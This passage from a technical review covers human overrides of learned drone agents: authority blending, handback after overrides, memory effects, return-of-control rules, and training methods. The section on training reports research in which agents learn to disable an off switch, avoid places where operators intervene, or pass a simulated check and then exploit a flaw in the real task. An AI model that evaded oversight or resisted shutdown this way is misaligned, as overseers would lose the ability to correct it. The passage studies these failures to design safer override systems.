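u = (1 − α)m + (0.5 + 0.5α)h.

As the operator takes over, α rises from 0 to 1 and the joystick goes from half effect to full effect. If the signal drops out during the transition, the vessel returns to automatic control. Christensen and colleagues say the formula guarantees at least 50% human authority, which is a little misleading because the joystick and software weights add up to more than 1 until the transition ends. If the operator and the software give equal and opposite commands, the vessel follows the software until α reaches one third.

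For a drone team, a priority list is the better default because it avoids the averaging problem and needs no continuous input from the operator. However, the operator's mistakes then take full effect, and a straight line to a waypoint can pass through a building, so the waypoint follower needs its own obstacle avoidance or a safety controller above it.

### Giving the waypoint to the policy as a goal

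Designers can also give the operator's waypoint to the learned policy as another observation and let the policy fly there. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator for training drones, includes a task of this kind. The policy receives the next waypoint's position and the drone's own motion. It earns 10 points for reaching the waypoint. At each step, it loses 0.1 points for each metre between the drone and the waypoint and 0.01 points for each radian per second of rotation.

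The advantage is that a single policy can handle the waypoint and everything else together. With suitable training, it could steer the drone around a building or make room for a teammate on the way, which a simple waypoint follower cannot do. It would also avoid a sudden switch between controllers.

The drawback is that the drone is no longer guaranteed to obey the operator, because the policy has learned to trade the waypoint off against whatever else its training rewarded. In the example above, the reward function penalises being a metre further from the waypoint as much per step as rotating 10 radians a second faster. If the designers added a large reward for staying near the intruder, the drone might ignore a waypoint that led away from the intruder, and nobody could find this out by reading the network's settings. With a priority list, the same choice is written in one line of code that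 anyone can check.

A policy trained with a goal also needs a defined behavior for when it has none. *AirPlayground* (2026), a test of drone navigation in simulated copies of real places, compared seven methods with and without a goal, and all seven had lower success rates without one. This is expected, since the test still scored them on reaching a target they had no information about, but it shows that a designer cannot leave the goal blank and expect good results. The training has to include flights with no waypoint and a useful task to do during them.

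The two designs can work together. The follower at the top of the priority list could be a policy trained to reach waypoints safely, with the team's usual policy below it. The list would guarantee that the waypoint takes priority, and the learned follower would control how the drone gets there. El Moujtahid and colleagues' platform should allow this, because it lets designers choose how each controller works, and its path-following controller is only one example.

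### How well people and agents defended the airport

Islam and colleagues' study is the most direct test of this kind of override on a drone team, although it used only simulated drones. Five defenders start near a restricted zone in a two-dimensional space, and one intruder starts about 1,000 metres away. All the drones have a top speed of 10 metres a second. Radar scans for the intruder once a second and misses it 5% of the time. The defenders win if any of them gets within 10 metres of the intruder before it enters the zone.

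The agents learned by reinforcement learning. They gained a point for stopping the intruder, lost a point for letting it through, and received smaller rewards for getting closer to it. At each step an agent could only turn one way or the other. In the simpler scenario the intruder followed three fixed waypoints, and in the harder one it passed through a single random waypoint. Islam and colleagues compared the agents with a hand-written rule and with people who directed all five drones. *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, describes the rule as sending the closest defender straight at the intruder.

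| Who directed the defenders | Success, fixed route | Success, random waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 62% | 64% |
| Hand-written rule | 60% | 53% |
| Trained agents | about 90% | about 80% |

The trained agents were clearly better at this task than the volunteers. This is weaker evidence that they would outperform trained operators, because 80% of those surveyed had no experience of drone control or defence. In the earlier account, Islam and colleagues attribute the low human score partly to the time people needed to get used to the interface. However, the volunteers had the advantage of being able to pause the simulation to think, which they could not do at a real airport.

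The volunteers also corrected trained agents by setting waypoints when they thought the agents were going wrong. Islam and colleagues then trained new agents on 500 successful flights that included corrections. In the harder scenario, these agents exceeded an 80% success rate within 1,000 practice runs. Agents trained without examples needed 3,500 runs to reach about the same level according to one part of the study, and 5,000 or more according to another, so the corrections cut the number of runs by a factor of at least 3.5. Islam and colleagues also report a final success rate about 10% higher.

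Those 1,000 runs don't include the training of the agents that people corrected. A fairer comparison is with new agents that learned from 500 flights by trained agents without corrections, since they had a similar head start. The agents that learned from corrections still did significantly better, and they also beat agents that learned from 500 flights directed entirely by people. One likely reason is that the corrected flights covered more of the airspace than either of the other sets, so the new agents saw more kinds of situations. Learning from overrides can also create bad incentives, which designers have to deal with during training.

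### Was correcting easier than controlling?

After each round, the volunteers rated their workload from 1 to 21 on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They found correcting trained agents less mentally demanding, rushed, effortful and frustrating than directing all the drones, and thought they had performed better. Physical demand did not differ noticeably, as one would expect for a task done with a mouse.

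The difference in mental demand was large. A randomly chosen score from the full-control round is higher than one from the other round about 93% of the time. The result for feeling rushed was much weaker (p = 0.043) and would not be statistically significant after the usual adjustment for testing six scales.

Dropout and task order may both have skewed these results. Thirty people volunteered, but only 11 completed both the flights and the survey, and those who gave up may have felt differently about the task. Everyone did 30 to 40 runs with full control before moving on to correcting agents. By then they knew the interface and how the intruder tended to move, so the second round would probably have felt easier whatever they were doing. Having half the volunteers start with corrections would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the control method.

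The wording of the questions adds to the problem, because participants had to rate how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", and the first round had no previous round. The two sets of scores may therefore not measure the same thing. Correcting a good agent is still quite likely to be less work than directing five drones, because the operator has fewer decisions to make, but the study doesn't show how much less.

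### Does the live team do better?

Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration outperforms both people and agents working alone. Their success rates show only that agents trained on human corrections outperform agents trained without them. They report no success rate for a person and trained agents defending the airport together. The volunteers' better "performance" when correcting agents was self-rated.

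Overrides could make a good team worse. Suppose the agents win 80% of the time alone. Let r be the share of their losses that an operator turns into wins, and s the share of their wins that the operator spoils. The team's success rate is then

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2r.

If the agents win 80% of the time on their own, the operator helps only if r, the share of losses rescued, is more than four times s, the share of wins spoiled. An operator who rescues 30% of the losses and spoils 5% of the wins raises the success rate to 82%, but one who rescues the same share and spoils 10% of the wins lowers it to 78%. The operator has to be more selective when the agents are better. With agents that win 90% of the time, r has to be more than nine times s.

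An override might turn a win into a loss because the detour takes time. At 10 metres a second, a drone takes 20 seconds to reach a waypoint 200 metres away. An intruder flying straight in from 1,000 metres reaches the zone in 100 seconds, so the detour uses a fifth of the time available, or two fifths if the drone has to come back.

Suppose a defender at the edge of the zone flies straight at the intruder. The two approach each other at 20 metres a second and meet after 50 seconds, 500 metres from the zone. If the operator first sends the defender 200 metres to one side and back, the intruder is 600 metres away when the defender starts towards it, and they meet 300 metres from the zone. A detour of 500 metres each way would take the full 100 seconds the intruder needs to reach the zone. If the defender misses, it has little chance of recovering, because it is no faster than the intruder and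 cannot catch it from behind.

Diverting one defender may do little harm if another is in a good position, since one is enough to stop the intruder. Sending all five to the wrong place is much more dangerous. An operator who wants to test a hunch about the intruder's route should therefore send one or two drones and leave the rest to their agents.

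## Returning control to the agent

Handback is the moment when an override ends and the drone follows its agent's commands again. It can be dangerous even after a perfect override, because the drone is now somewhere its agent did not choose and may be pointing the wrong way with other aircraft nearby. If the agent has a memory, it also contains the results of turns the agent never commanded.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (October 2026) studied both problems in a simulator. They found that overrides of one or two seconds made an agent fail missions it would otherwise have completed. Agents that received information about the override failed much less often.

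### A task that needs memory

In the simulation, one drone crosses a square 20 metres wide at a constant 1.5 metres a second. It has to reach a destination without hitting any of ten other aircraft, which move at 0.5 metres a second and sometimes change direction at random. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the agent chooses how sharply to turn.

The agent receives the positions of at most three nearby aircraft, and these are often slightly out of date or missing. It sees the destination's location for half a second, then has to fly for four seconds without it. An agent with no memory succeeded only about 10% of the time with three other aircraft, while an agent with memory exceeded a 75% success rate at every stage of training, up to the full ten.

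This agent uses a long short-term memory network, which carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At each step the network keeps part of the old memory and adds some new information, and it learns from training how much of each to use. Conrad and colleagues could estimate the drone's current position, its position a second earlier, and its distance from the nearest aircraft using only this memory.

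As with a priority list, the drone carries out a supervisor's action during an override and the agent's action the rest of the time. The supervisor can be a person or another program. The agent continues to observe, propose actions and update its memory during an override. Formally, this arrangement is a modified-action decision process, in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. The ordinary agent can observe the drone's recent turns but cannot tell who commanded them.

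### Matched flights with and without an override

To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same starting positions and random numbers. The agent flew all of one run, and a supervisor took over for part of the other. They counted a mission as lost when the agent succeeded without the override and failed with it. They left out pairs of runs with a collision during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, to avoid blaming the agent for a supervisor's bad flying.

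The harm depended on what the supervisor did. A supervisor that deliberately steered away from the destination and towards other aircraft caused lost missions in 25% of pairs when it took over for one second and 30% when it took over for two. One that flew straight ahead, as a drone might during a lost link, led to 23% lost missions when it took over for two seconds. A supervisor that knew the exact position of every aircraft did the least harm.

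These figures probably overstate the net harm, because the lost-mission rate does not subtract flights that succeeded with an override but would have failed without one. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time with or without an override, and the two outcomes are independent. If each flight were run both ways, the agent would succeed without the override and fail with it in 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of pairs, even though the override made no difference on average.

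Comparing different patterns of override for the same agent is more informative:

| Overrides in one flight | Total time | Lost missions |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 2 seconds | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 2 seconds | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 2 seconds | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 3 seconds | about 35% |

One long override did much more harm than four short ones with the same total length. The agent probably recovers partly between overrides, as its memory refills with the results of its own actions. The last row supports this, since three separate one-second overrides did less harm than a single two-second override.

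### Transplanting the memory

An override changes both the drone's position and the agent's memory, so the matched flights can't show which change causes the failures. To separate the two, Conrad and colleagues took the agent's memory at the end of a two-second override and put it into the matching drone that had flown without an override. That drone kept its own position and current observation, so only its memory changed. This raised the collision rate after handback by 4.6% (presumably percentage points).

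This shows that a change in memory can cause collisions by itself, but it is weaker evidence of how many collisions the memory causes after a real override. After two seconds, the two drones could be about 4 metres apart, so the transplanted memory came from a different place than the drone's own position. After a real override, the memory at least comes from the drone's own flight.

The problem probably lasts because of a feedback loop. The agent's altered memory leads to a different turn, the turn leads to different observations, and those alter the memory again. In another test, Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and uninterrupted agents identical observations after handback, and the differences between their memories faded. The differences faded much less in actual flights, where each agent received observations from its own position.

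### Why resetting the memory made things worse

Collisions increased when Conrad and colleagues erased the agent's memory at handback. The reset removed misleading information about the override, but it also removed everything useful the agent had learned about its surroundings.

An agent that loses its memory at a random moment has an 89% chance of not knowing where to go, because the destination is hidden for 40 of every 45 steps. It may have to wait up to four seconds to find out, and the drone covers 6 metres in that time, almost a third of the width of the area.

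Two gentler remedies did not reliably help either. One froze the agent's observations at the start of the override, and the other blanked them until it ended. Both keep the supervisor's manoeuvres out of the agent's memory, but they also hide where the drone and the other aircraft have moved.

### Telling the agent about the override

At each step, the redesigned agents also receive the action they proposed at the previous step and a yes-or-no signal showing whether a supervisor replaced it. An agent can then learn to respond differently to turns it chose and turns a supervisor imposed. Conrad and colleagues built three networks that use this information in different ways.

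- The dual-feature network processes the surroundings and the override information separately, then stores both in one memory.
- The dual-memory network stores them in two separate memories and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated network uses the override information to strengthen, weaken or shift each feature of the surroundings before storing it.

They also changed how the agents learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if the result was better than expected. Suppose the agent proposes a left turn, the supervisor turns right, and the drone avoids a collision. Ordinary training could then reward the agent for the left turn, which never happened. The masked update prevents this by setting the learning signal for the agent's action to zero at every step the supervisor controlled:

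learning signal used = original signal × w,

where w is 1 if the agent controlled the drone and 0 if the supervisor did. Training still runs the memory through the overridden steps, so the agent can learn what to remember from them. A second network, which predicts how well the flight will go, also continues to learn from those steps.

The share of training flights with an override rose gradually from zero to half. The ordinary agent had the same training, so practice with overrides can't explain the differences in the table.

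| Type of override | Result | Ordinary agent | Redesigned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled | Lost missions | 23% | 7–14% |
| Safety program, likelier to step in as aircraft got closer | Lost missions | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | Lost missions | 65% | 21–25% |

With scheduled overrides, the best results were 74% fewer collisions and 69% fewer lost missions. When nobody interrupted them, the redesigned agents succeeded about as often as the ordinary agent, or more often. Some of them may fly better in general, which could account for part of the improvement.

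The dual-memory network was the least successful of the three. It lost about 47% of missions when a safety program stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 metres. This was little better than the ordinary agent, while the dual-feature network lost about 24%. Conrad and colleagues suggest that override information helps more when it affects what the agent remembers about its surroundings. The dual-memory network uses this information only when choosing an action.

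For the human test, one operator flew 40 episodes with each of the four designs, stepping in once per episode to avoid a collision or redirect the drone. With 40 flights per design, the gap between 65% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance. But only one person chose when to step in and how to steer, so another operator might get quite different results.

### From two seconds to a waypoint detour

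Scheduled overrides lasted at most two seconds, and the safety program could take over for at most six. A 20-second flight to a waypoint is 200 steps at the simulator's rate, ten times as many as the longest override the redesigned agents practised. Longer overrides did more harm within the range tested, but the damage might level off once the agent's memory contains little from before the override. Designers should train and test agents with overrides as long as those operators will use.

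The simulated drone also flew in two dimensions at constant speed, and it had no teammates. Conrad and colleagues recommend training more copies of each network from different random starting points, since a good result may partly reflect a lucky training run. The experiment is good evidence that handback can be dangerous for an agent with memory, but designers can't use it to estimate how often a real drone team would crash.

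An agent without memory avoids only part of the problem. The defenders in the airport simulation use observations from three time steps. At one observation a second, they lose their record of an override within about three seconds of handback, but they may still be in a bad position to stop the intruder.

### Automatic or confirmed return

After an override, the agent can take over again immediately (automatic return), or the drone can wait until the operator agrees (confirmed return). The airport simulator uses automatic return once no waypoints are left. The PX4 autopilot uses confirmed return after manual flying. According to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, moving the control sticks normally takes a drone out of its planned mission, and the mission resumes only when the pilot switches back to it.

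In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for returning control to the system automatically. If an intervention ends by itself after a certain time or event, users can't forget to switch back or wrongly believe they have done so. Herrmann adds that users must be able to tell clearly when the system has resumed control.

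The case for confirmation is that the operator may know something the agent doesn't. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes that control should pass from a person to an agent only when both agree. Suppose an operator moves a drone away from a field where a rescue helicopter is about to land. If the agent can't detect the helicopter and control returns automatically, the drone may fly straight back. Requiring confirmation would prevent this only until the operator confirmed, so the operator also needs to mark the field as a no-fly zone.

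Confirmation takes time, especially with several drones. If a drone had to wait for confirmation once every ten minutes, and each wait was as long as it was for detections with the busy operators in Robinson and colleagues' experiment, the drone would spend about 17% of its time doing nothing.

Research on cars suggests that having to restart the automation may also discourage people from stepping in. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars that can steer within a lane. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while Tesla's switches off until the driver restarts it. General Motors' system can restart by itself once the driver has centred the car and stopped steering.

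The survey showed owners a video of a truck and trailer touching the lane line and asked whether they would drive on hands-free. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving. The other owners may have wanted to avoid the nuisance of restarting their systems. However, the situations were imagined, and different kinds of drivers may buy different cars. Drivers also tended to think their system stayed on during a correction even when it didn't, so a drone's display should show who is in control.

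A system can also make automatic return conditional. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* says that a car that has stopped in traffic should not start again by itself if the driver is looking away or the stop has lasted too long. For a drone team, the reason the override ended is a useful condition:

| How the override ended | Suggested return |
|---|---|
| Drone reached its last waypoint | Automatic after a 10-second countdown, which the operator can stop |
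| Operator deleted the last waypoint | Automatic |
| Waypoint expired before the drone reached it | Hold, alert the operator and wait a limited time for confirmation |
| Operator stopped flying by hand | Confirmed |
| Safety controller cleared a conflict | Automatic, to the operator's waypoint if one is still active |

These settings are illustrative, like the times in the authority table. They require confirmation only when something went wrong or the operator was doing more than choosing a destination. A drone also needs a fallback in case confirmation never comes, such as flying home when its battery runs low.

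### Holding position and checking the agent first

During the countdown, a quadrotor can hover and a fixed-wing drone can circle. This gives the operator time to object and the software time to update the positions of nearby aircraft. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that a robot stay in a safe state and alert the operator if a transfer of control from robot to person fails. A drone should do the same if its agent fails to take over from the operator.

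Having a drone hover before handback doesn't necessarily repair the agent's memory, because hovering for ten seconds extends the override by ten seconds. The agent in Conrad and colleagues' simulation always flew at the same speed, so hovering would have been completely unfamiliar to it. Designers who want a drone to hover before handback should include hovering in the agent's training.

While a person is in control, the software can check what the agent would do next. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested this approach on a pair of robot arms. The agent keeps proposing movements in the background, and the software compares these and the camera images with recordings of successful attempts. It returns control only after two good matches in a row.

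In ten trials, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres to make the agent fail, and the software returned control at the right time in every trial. A version that compared only the images recognised 56% of the opportunities to return control, and 56% of its returns were correct. An agent can therefore be in familiar surroundings and still be about to do the wrong thing. Ten trials of one task with robot arms are limited evidence for drones, but a drone could run a similar check by simulating the next few seconds of the agent's flight and looking for conflicts.

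Some systems return control only when the agent and the person agree. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which returns control when the robot's action matches the supervisor's and the estimated risk is low enough. This is a poor rule for waypoint overrides, because operators usually set a waypoint when they want the drone to do something its agent would not. Tang and Zhi found a similar problem with an earlier system, LazyDAgger, which never returned control in their trials because the person and the agent disagreed so much during recovery.

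### Bringing the agent and its teammates up to date

An agent may need to know what happened during an override, not just that one occurred. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a general-purpose AI agent operates a simulated robot and sometimes hands control to a trained policy. The policy receives the same instructions every time, with no record of which stages are finished, so it can undo completed work. In one episode, the agent placed a cup on a saucer and checked the placement before handing control back to the policy, and the episode ended with a score of zero. Similarly, a search drone could go back over woodland that the operator had just used it to search.

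PX4 handles a simple version of this problem with fixed rules. When a mission resumes after the pilot paused it, a drone that was only travelling flies from its current position to the waypoint it was heading for. A drone that was taking survey photographs goes back to the previous waypoint and repeats the leg from there, so that the pause leaves no gap in the survey.

The handback should also leave a record for people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording who or what was in control, when this changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. Without that last item, the operator and the software might each wait for the other to act.

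The software should also notify the other drones when an operator returns a drone to autonomous control. If they have divided up that drone's area, its old route may now lead into theirs. Before handback, the software should put the drone back into the pool of available drones and divide the remaining work again, using the drone's current position and battery level. In the search system described in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the operator can change which areas each drone covers. This is useful for correcting a bad plan, but operators shouldn't have to do it after every detour.

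It is often better to keep the existing plan during a short detour. A drone that flies 200 metres to a clearing and back at 10 metres a second is away for 40 seconds, plus the time it spends there. At the same speed, another drone 300 metres away needs 30 seconds to reach the area the first drone left and another 30 to return. Reassigning the work would gain little unless the work was urgent or the first drone was likely to stay away much longer.

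### Preventing rapid switching

Suppose a safety controller takes over whenever another aircraft comes within 20 metres and returns control as soon as the gap exceeds 20 metres. If the agent then resumes the same course, it immediately closes the gap again, and control may pass back and forth several times a second. The drone makes little progress, and the operator can't tell whether the agent or the safety controller is flying it.

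The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The safety program in Conrad and colleagues' experiment took over at 2 metres and normally waited until every aircraft was at least 3 metres away before returning control. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework tested in simulation and on real drones, uses the same idea. It returns control only when the drone is in a "safer" region, from which no command by the agent could make the drone unsafe within the next two checks.

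That condition prevents an immediate reversal, but it guarantees the agent only one checking period of control. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second and the software checks it ten times a second. The drone can cover 2 metres in two checking periods, so, ignoring the time needed to turn, the safety controller has to take over within 2 metres of a boundary. If it returned control at exactly 2 metres, it might have to take over again a tenth of a second later. If it waited until the drone was 12 metres away, the agent would have control for at least a second. A wider margin reduces switching further, but keeps the drone under the safety controller for longer.

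Designers can also require a minimum time before control returns to the agent. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule for a delivery robot. The learned controller regains control only if its next action is safe and a fixed time has passed since the safety controller took over. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) instead requires the risk to have been acceptable for a set number of seconds, which is better for long conflicts. With a five-second minimum, the agent of a drone that had been avoiding another aircraft for ten seconds could regain control as soon as the path cleared under the first rule, but would have to wait another five seconds under the second.

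Both timers should delay only the return of control to the agent. An operator's new command should take effect at once, subject only to the safety controller, so that the operator can set another waypoint if the agent takes over and immediately heads the wrong way.

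## Training agents that people will override

An agent that practises with overrides learns from them, whether or not its designers meant it to. Suppose an operator keeps stopping a delivery drone as it approaches a car park. Depending on the training method, the agent could learn:

- to do the task better, for example by crossing the car park at a greater height
- to ignore the stops and keep choosing the same route
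- to avoid the stops by flying where the operator doesn't intervene
- to rely on the stops, flying carelessly because someone has always prevented a crash.

If designers freeze the policy before take-off, the agent can't learn any of this in flight, but the problem returns when they retrain it on its flight records.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong look for ways to train agents so that overrides have no lasting effect on the agent's own policy. They give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

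An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the overrides, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent estimates the value of its actions. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

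- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually carried out.

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about the best policy while the drone follows a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the drone actually does, including any overrides.

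Suppose a drone earns 6 points for taking a long route. A shorter route leads to a checkpoint, where continuing earns 10 points and landing earns nothing. The operator makes the drone land there on half its flights. Without discounting, Q-learning estimates the value of the short route at 10 points, because continuing is the best action at the checkpoint. Sarsa's estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, so a Sarsa agent learns to take the long route. It would do the same whenever the operator stopped more than 40% of the flights.

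Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe-Sarsa, changes one term in the agent's update so that it uses the next action the agent's own policy would have chosen, even if the operator imposed a different one. The value of the short route then rises back to 10.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations that the agent can observe fully, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If an operator always lands the drone at the checkpoint, the agent can't try continuing and never learns what that is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disregard a share of overrides during training, and reduce that share towards zero. One schedule they allow sets the share to 1/ln(t) at step t. The agent would still disregard about 7% of overrides after a million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a real drone is flying over a car park.

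Ignoring overrides also has drawbacks. While the operator keeps stopping half the flights, the drone on the short route averages 5 points when it could have earned 6. The agent also doesn't prepare for interruptions it could foresee, such as an airspace closure at noon. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

More importantly, methods for safe interruptibility assume that the designers have rewarded the right things. If the designers forgot to penalise flying low over people, the operator's stops may be the only evidence of the mistake, but a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from them.

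### Which training methods work around an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. An ordinary decision process specifies the possible situations and actions, what each action leads to, and the rewards. Their modified-action version also specifies the probability that each action is executed, given the current situation and the agent's entire policy. It includes the entire policy because a supervisor might test the agent in other situations before deciding whether to intervene.

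An agent can work around an override rule by steering towards situations where overrides are rarer, or by changing its policy so that it doesn't trigger one. Langlois and Everitt worked out which training methods encourage each response and checked their predictions in small simulations. In one, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal.

| Training method | Avoids situations with overrides | Changes its action to prevent an override | Disabled the off switch |
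|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Sarsa with the Safe-Sarsa change | No | No | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and favour those with the most reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the off-switch test, wrongly attributed such differences to whether a method was off-policy or on-policy. The modified Sarsa in the table is still on-policy, but it ignores overrides because its updates use the agent's own next action.

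Another simulation offered the agent a real task or a simulated one. The real task paid more, and both had a flaw that the agent could exploit for an extra point. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and forced it to abort, at a cost of 3 points, if it exploited the flaw there. Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times and got the same result every time:

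- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and were caught.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody would stop it.
- Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable because they make the faulty reward obvious. The result is also relevant to checks that simulate an agent's next few seconds before handback. An agent trained with such a check could learn to pass it and then fly differently, if it can tell the check from a real flight. Leaving the check out of training removes that incentive.

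What designers record matters as much as the method they choose. In the checkpoint example, the record has to show that the drone landed. If it instead shows "continue", the action the agent proposed, continuing seems to earn nothing half the time, so its value falls to 5 and even Q-learning switches to the long route.

Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid things that change its actions. In a third simulation, drinking whisky earned the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with the methods that led them to ignore the off switch also ignored this effect and drank the whisky. A damaged motor could similarly make a drone do something other than what the agent commanded. Designers could therefore record the executed action when an operator overrides the agent, and the commanded action when a motor is faulty, so that the agent learns to avoid only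 the damage.

These simulations had only a few situations or a small grid, so they are better evidence for the theory than for how a large neural network would behave. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether methods that adjust a policy directly, as many neural-network methods do, can easily be made safely interruptible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them. A priority list does this, and it ensures that a waypoint takes effect once the operator has set it. But a drone can avoid being overridden without tampering, by learning to take the long route around places where the operator would intervene.

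### How one drone's override affects the others

In a team, an agent can learn from overrides of its teammates even if nobody ever overrides it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car gets more reward for going faster, so it learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from braking. If Adam later needs to slow down because of snow, he can't do it safely.

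The same thing can happen in a task without danger, where designers may get no warning of it. Suppose two drones score a point when they search the same bank of a river, one with a searchlight and the other with a camera. The camera drone chooses the north bank 90% of the time, so the searchlight drone averages 0.9 points by going north and 0.1 by going south. If the operator overrides the camera drone on half its flights and sends it south, those averages become 0.45 for north and 0.55 for south. The searchlight drone learns to go south, and when the overrides stop, the two drones search the same bank on only 10% of flights unless they learn again.

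Agents that learn the value of everyone's actions together don't have this problem, because searching the same bank is worth a point whoever chose it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents can remain unaffected by interruptions, but the number of combinations they have to learn about grows quickly as drones are added. Five drones with three possible actions each have 243 combinations.

For agents that learn separately, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent whenever any agent in the team has been interrupted, and discarding those steps from training. Their standard, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that agents continue to try every action in every situation, and that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given situation and set of actions. It does not require each agent to reach its best policy, because in a team the best policy depends on what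 the others are learning.

Discarding every training step in which any drone is overridden loses a larger share of the data as the team grows. If the operator overrides each drone in 10% of steps, independently of the others, a team of five loses 41% of its training steps and a team of 20 loses 88%. The masked update that Conrad and colleagues used discards less because it removes only the learning signal for the overridden drone's own action. However, it was designed for one drone and wouldn't correct what the teammates learn.

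The remedy also assumes that the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the step, not on what happens during it. Suppose a gust pushes a drone towards a wall, the operator takes over, and the software marks the whole step as interrupted. Discarding that step removes the gust from the data, and the agent may learn that gusts never happen there. Designers should keep the steps that led up to an override and discard only those the operator controlled.

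The proof covers agents that observe everything and store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network might adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into. They suggest giving more weight in training to experience from long after the last interruption.

### Relying on being rescued

An agent that never experiences a crash may not learn how to prevent one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, of learned agents, trained 880 agents in simulation, many of them with a safety monitor that replaced unsafe commands. They then tested the agents with and without the monitor. These results are for docking a spacecraft, using one common on-policy method and one type of monitor:

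| Task | Penalty for needing the monitor | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence less likely but did not reliably prevent it. Chance also played a large part, as agents with the same training but different random starting points could differ in whether they came to depend on the monitor. Agents that trained without a monitor and lost points for breaking the safety limits were among the most consistently successful. That is a good option in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage.

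An agent's dependence on a monitor is not necessarily a fault if the monitor will always be there. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied a small quadrotor with a safety filter, software that changes unsafe commands just enough to make them safe. An agent trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately. Results were best when a penalty proportional to the square of each correction was subtracted from the agent's reward during training. *FAITH* (2026) likewise found that agents earned less reward when they had not trained through the filter they would later use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training with a filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays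 on afterwards.

An operator is much less dependable than an onboard filter at correcting an agent's unsafe actions, because the link may fail or the operator may be busy with another drone. Designers should therefore train the agent with the filter, but make sure it can fly safely when the operator does nothing.

### Using overrides as lessons

Learning from interventions treats each override as evidence of what the agent should have done. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several ways to do this with robots. Sirius has the robot imitate the operator's corrections. HIL-SERL adds the corrections to both its demonstrations and the robot's ordinary experience, and learns from both. RLIF penalises the robot when the operator takes over, so the operator doesn't have to control the robot well.

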